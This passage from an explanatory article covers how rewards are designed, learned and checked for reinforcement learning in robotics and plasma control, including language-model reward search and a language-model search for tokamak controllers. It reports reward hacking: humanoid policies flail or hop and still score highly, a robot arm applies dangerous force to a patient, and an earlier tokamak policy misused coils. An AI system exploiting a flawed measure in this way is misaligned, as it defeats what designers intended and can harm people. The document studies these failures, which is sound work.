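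The language model also seems to make fewer elementary mistakes than the students who wrote rewards for the cabinet task. In one part of the search for a recipe, a program checked whether each candidate gave a skilled policy more reward than a random one. The program rejected none of roughly 600 candidates, whereas two of the students' twelve rewards had a wrong sign. But the robot benchmarks are public, so the language model's training data may include their rewards, an advantage it would not have with a new scientific instrument.

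### High scores for strange behaviour

Two members of the team rated 257 video clips of the trained policies without knowing which method had produced each clip. They judged whether the robot completed the task and, for most clips, whether it did so naturally. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark's score, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ratings and the score rank the clips in the same order.

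| Tasks | Average score | Average human rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm moves objects) | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies) | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax (robot arm helps a patient) | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (humanoid walks or crawls) | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The two kinds of disagreement have different causes. On HumanoidBench, the expert-written reward scored unnatural movement too highly. Nine of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the reward that counts as success, but the raters found all nine unnatural, and some flailed wildly. The team also wrote two simple programs that earned similar rewards by hopping backwards or rocking in place, which shows that the reward was at fault and not only the search.

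On Assistax, people judged the robot too generously because the videos did not show everything that mattered. The robot's arm could reach the patient and look correctly placed without making proper contact. One policy that scored well at scratching an itch pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons at one point. That is about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

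The raters also wrote the paper, and they agreed less about naturalness than about completion. Their naturalness ratings were firmer for the humanoid policies on HumanoidBench, where 70 of the 73 ratings were the lowest possible and the raters were highly confident in all 73. The image-reading model was least accurate on the policies with the highest scores, so a search that relies on it gets less accurate ratings as its policies improve. On those policies, its ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for people.

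### The loop still needs a designer's measure

Someone has to decide what counts as a good policy before a search can choose between rewards. On three of the benchmark's four groups of tasks, most methods that used a score ranked their candidates by the reward experts had written for the task. That reward therefore determined which candidates were kept, even though the language model never saw its formula.

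A user's description of a task may also conflict with the expert-written test for success, as *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (Heng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out. For example, a user may ask for a humanoid to stand up, while the test checks only whether its torso is above a certain height, so a jumping robot could pass.

Heng and colleagues use a separate language model to make the description and the test agree before the search begins. The model can also write a test for a new task, using a test from another task in the same simulator as an example. This removes more of the expert's work, but if language models write both the reward and the test, they may omit the same thing from both, so an expert would still have to check the test against the physics.

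### Learning a reward from comparisons

When nobody can write a good measure, people may still be able to say which of two attempts is better. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, describe the usual way to learn a reward from such comparisons, which relies on the *Bradley-Terry model*. If a reward gives two attempts totals of $G_1$ and $G_2$, the model assumes that a person prefers the first with probability

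$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{G_1}}{e^{G_1}+e^{G_2}}$$

Two options with equal total rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 2 gives the higher-scoring option an 88% chance. The program adjusts the reward to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. It can then train a policy on that reward as if an expert had written it. The reward may be a weighted sum of known quantities or a neural network that learns which quantities to use.

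Comparisons can also test a reward that someone has already written. This is the purpose of the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, the agreement score that Muslimani and colleagues introduced in 2025. If there are no ties, it is

$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{P+Q}$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Unlike a simple inspection of the formula, the coefficient takes into account how rewards add up over an attempt. Potential-based shaping does not affect it if episodes never end and the attempts in each pair start from the same distribution of states.

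We can compare four behaviours in the earlier driving example: a successful trip, staying parked, a crash, and a mixture with one crash in ten trips. The mixture earns 4 on average and staying parked earns 0, so the mixture ranks higher under the reward. Most people would choose the parked car. If their ranking matches the reward's on the other five pairs, the coefficient is $(5-1)/6$, or about 0.67. One disagreement is easy to notice among six pairs, but a single dangerous error among 148 pairs would still leave a coefficient of 0.99. Designers therefore need to check which pairs are ranked differently as well as the overall score.

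In the 2025 study described earlier, the coefficient raised practitioners' success at picking the better of two rewards from 65% to 93%, and adding a chart of the rankings raised it to 95%. The task in the 2026 study was harder, because the 11 participants had to set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. All 11 could see the total reward for each attempt, but only six saw the coefficient. Policies trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five.

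The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were very small. The reported average and standard error for the group without the coefficient imply that one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four people's rewards hardly ever did. The coefficient also saved participants little work, since they changed the weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it.

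Muslimani and colleagues therefore turned the coefficient into a training objective for the reward itself. The program minimises

$$L=1-\mathbb{E}\left[y\tanh\big(\alpha(G_1-G_2)\big)\right]$$

where $y$ is 1 if the person preferred the first attempt and −1 otherwise, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the objective responds to differences. The $\tanh$ function levels off, so a pair that the reward ranks very wrongly has almost no influence on further changes. This limits the harm from mistaken labels. By the same logic, it could lead the program to ignore a rare but correct warning.

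With 148 comparisons, the learned lunar-lander rewards produced successful landings 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the usual Bradley-Terry method and 100% for the simulator's own reward. The difference between the two learned rewards was not statistically significant. Learning a neural-network reward for a hopping robot was harder. The program used an average of 5,700 comparisons per person, derived from people's ratings, and the resulting policies earned about 1,011 points, compared with 2,540 for policies trained on the true reward.

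The new objective did better in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The program learned from 1,429 comparisons how much to reward progress along the track, and the resulting policy's average best lap was 270.7 seconds, compared with 277.7 for the usual method and 276.0 for the game's standard reward. In each comparison, the researchers labelled the attempt with the shorter lap time as better, so no person had to judge the attempts by eye. Scientists could use measurements in the same way to tune the weights of a training reward.

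### Demonstrations and written rewards as evidence

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from demonstrations by looking for one under which the demonstrated behaviour scores well compared with the alternatives. Heng and colleagues note that good demonstrations can be expensive and that more than one reward may explain them. For example, a driver who stays in one lane may dislike changing lanes or may have had no reason to.

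Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply similar reasoning to a reward that a person has written. They treat the formula as evidence of what the designer wanted, rather than as a complete definition. Their model assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it produces good behaviour in the environment the designer had in mind:

$$P(\tilde R\mid R^*)\propto\exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[R^*(\xi)\mid\tilde R,\tilde M\big]\right)$$

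Here $R^*$ is the reward the designer intended, $\tilde R$ is the one they wrote, and $\tilde M$ is the training environment. $R^*(\xi)$ is the intended reward for the behaviour $\xi$ that $\tilde R$ produces there. A larger $\beta$ means a more competent designer. The program works backwards from this to estimate how likely each possible intended reward is.

Suppose a designer trains a robot on maps with grass and dirt, and the robot later meets lava. A reward that ignores lava and one that heavily penalises it would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the written formula gives no evidence about lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the robot cautious by having it plan for the worst of several plausible rewards. In simple grid worlds, it avoided the lava though the designer had never mentioned it. It was less successful when the written reward relied on a classifier's terrain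 labels, because the method searched for rewards that are weighted sums of the raw sensor readings, which are harder to match to behaviour based on labels.

The caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that would be good. Calculating the probabilities takes a lot of computation, because the program has to work out what behaviour many possible rewards would produce. For a plasma, each reward could require another training run.

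Inverse reward design would probably not have prevented the misuse of coils on the Lausanne tokamak, because the policy had already learned it in the training environment. The method assumes that a written reward usually works well in that environment, so it would treat the use of those coils as evidence that the designer approved of it. It protects against situations the designer did not test, but it can reinforce a mistake the designer overlooked during testing.

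### What people can judge in an experiment

People cannot see magnetic flux and can barely judge contact force from a video. A display can make such quantities visible, but someone has to know what to display. At LIGO, the harmful tremor is so much smaller than the slow sway that it would be almost invisible on a graph of the mirror's angle over time, but it would be easy to see on a graph that separates the frequencies. An expert still needs to know which frequencies matter, whether that knowledge goes into a reward formula, a chart for human judges or the data for a language model.

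Asking people to compare outcomes is more promising for trade-offs that measurements cannot resolve. A physicist might find it hard to weight plasma pressure against safety, but could choose between a controller that reaches a pressure of 2.0 without disruptions and one that reaches 2.1 but loses one discharge in 20. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient allows such comparisons between distributions of outcomes. Comparing single discharges would be misleading, because a risky discharge that happened not to disrupt would look like a success.

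Demonstrations cannot help with a plasma that no machine has yet produced. Even where they exist, they may preserve the old controller's limits. LIGO's standard controller kept the angular error smaller than the learned one did, but added far more noise in the band that matters. A reward inferred from the standard controller's behaviour would probably favour the same balance, so the learner would gain little reward by finding a better one.

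A larger state space makes all of these methods harder to check. The lunar lander's designers needed to judge only a small set of landings to fit eight weights. A flexible reward for a plasma could depend on many more quantities, and the comparisons would provide little evidence about combinations missing from the examples.

### Adding known physics to a reward

Experts can give a program partial knowledge of a system without writing every reward by hand. A *reward machine* is a set of stages with rules for moving between them and a reward for each move. It records what has happened, so it can express tasks such as collecting the mail before delivering it.

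Ajeleye, Trivedi and Zamani (2025), in *Physics-Informed Reward Machines*, add quantities that change according to known equations. In one example, a robot has to deliver mail and coffee without hitting any ornaments, and the coffee must still be warm enough. The coffee's temperature $T$ changes as

$$\frac{dT}{dt}=-\alpha\,(T-T_e)$$

where $T_e$ is the temperature of the surroundings and $\alpha$ describes how quickly the cup exchanges heat. The robot does not need to discover this law by trial and error. The machine calculates the temperature and rewards a delivery only if the coffee is still warm enough.

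The program can also learn more from each step by calculating what reward the robot's move would have earned at another stage or with coffee at another temperature, and training on these imagined cases too. This resembles hindsight relabelling, but changes the recorded progress instead of the goal. The program can also calculate potentials for reward shaping by solving the machine as a small planning problem.

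In simulations of the office, two connected water tanks, room temperatures and road traffic, these additions generally sped up learning. In the office, the program reached the maximum reward in under 5,000 steps. The fastest method in an earlier study, which did not use the temperature equation, took about 20,000. The figures come from separate studies, so the equation may not explain the whole difference. The extra calculations also made runs longer. In one of the continuous tasks, using both additions increased the average run from about 2 minutes to 123.

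A plasma designer could use the same idea to track a coil's temperature or mechanical strain from its current, even if the main simulator calculates neither. But an expert would have to know the equation and think to include it. Ajeleye and colleagues also assume that the program detects every relevant event perfectly, and they divide continuous quantities into discrete levels. With ten levels each, five quantities have 100,000 combinations. The method is therefore best suited to a few quantities with well-understood behaviour, not to a complete description of a plasma.

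### Searching for a controller instead of a reward

Language models can also write the controller itself. No policy is trained, so this approach needs no training reward. In *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages*, Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026) tested it on a simulated tokamak. They used Praxist, a system in which several language-model agents write programs, test them and pass on what they learn to the next group.

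The simulated machine resembles MAST-U, a spherical tokamak in Britain. Every half millisecond, a controller adjusts 12 coil voltages to keep up to nine properties of the plasma on target. An evaluator tests each controller in 15 episodes of 100 steps and measures how long the plasma survives and how closely it follows the targets. These scores guide the agents' next attempts, so they largely serve the purpose of a reward in training. They do not need to give a useful signal at every step, because an agent can also read the code and the test results to work out what went wrong.

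The controller that Li and colleagues selected is a short set of control rules, not a neural network. They compared it with a conventional design based on MAST-U's control system and with a baseline that applies the planned voltages without feedback. Each error below is the level that 95% of steps stay within.

| Controller | Steps survived (of 1,500) | Episodes completed (of 15) | Error over the same period | Error over all surviving steps |
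|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 1,039 | 4 | 4.89 | 4.89 |
| Conventional | 1,222 | 11 | 2.99 | 4.42 |
| Praxist | 1,264 | 10 | 2.86 | 4.65 |

Praxist's controller survived slightly longer in total, but the conventional one completed one more episode. Which was more accurate depends on the measure. The benchmark's original measure, in the last column, includes every step a controller survives, so a controller that sustains a failing plasma for longer accumulates more large errors. Li and colleagues corrected for this by comparing all three over the period that the plasma survived without feedback. This leaves out the later steps, where the two feedback controllers differ most.

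The difference between these two controllers is too small to show which is better. Praxist's controller led the conventional design by 42 steps, but when the team repeated the same test, it survived 1,298 steps, a change of 34. Neither controller met the benchmark's accuracy standard, an error of at most 1.0. Both also received the plasma's true properties from the simulator instead of estimating them from sensors, so the results do not show that either would work on a real tokamak.

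The search took about 18 hours and ran for seven rounds, but the selected controller appeared in the first. In the later rounds, the agents tested variations of it and found which parts mattered. For example, flipping half the signs that determined how the coils corrected the plasma's shape made almost no difference, although an earlier, less careful comparison had suggested they were important. A continuation of the search found controllers that survived up to 1,481 steps but had larger errors on the original measure. To choose among them, physicists would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for longer survival, the same decision they face when setting the weights of a reward.
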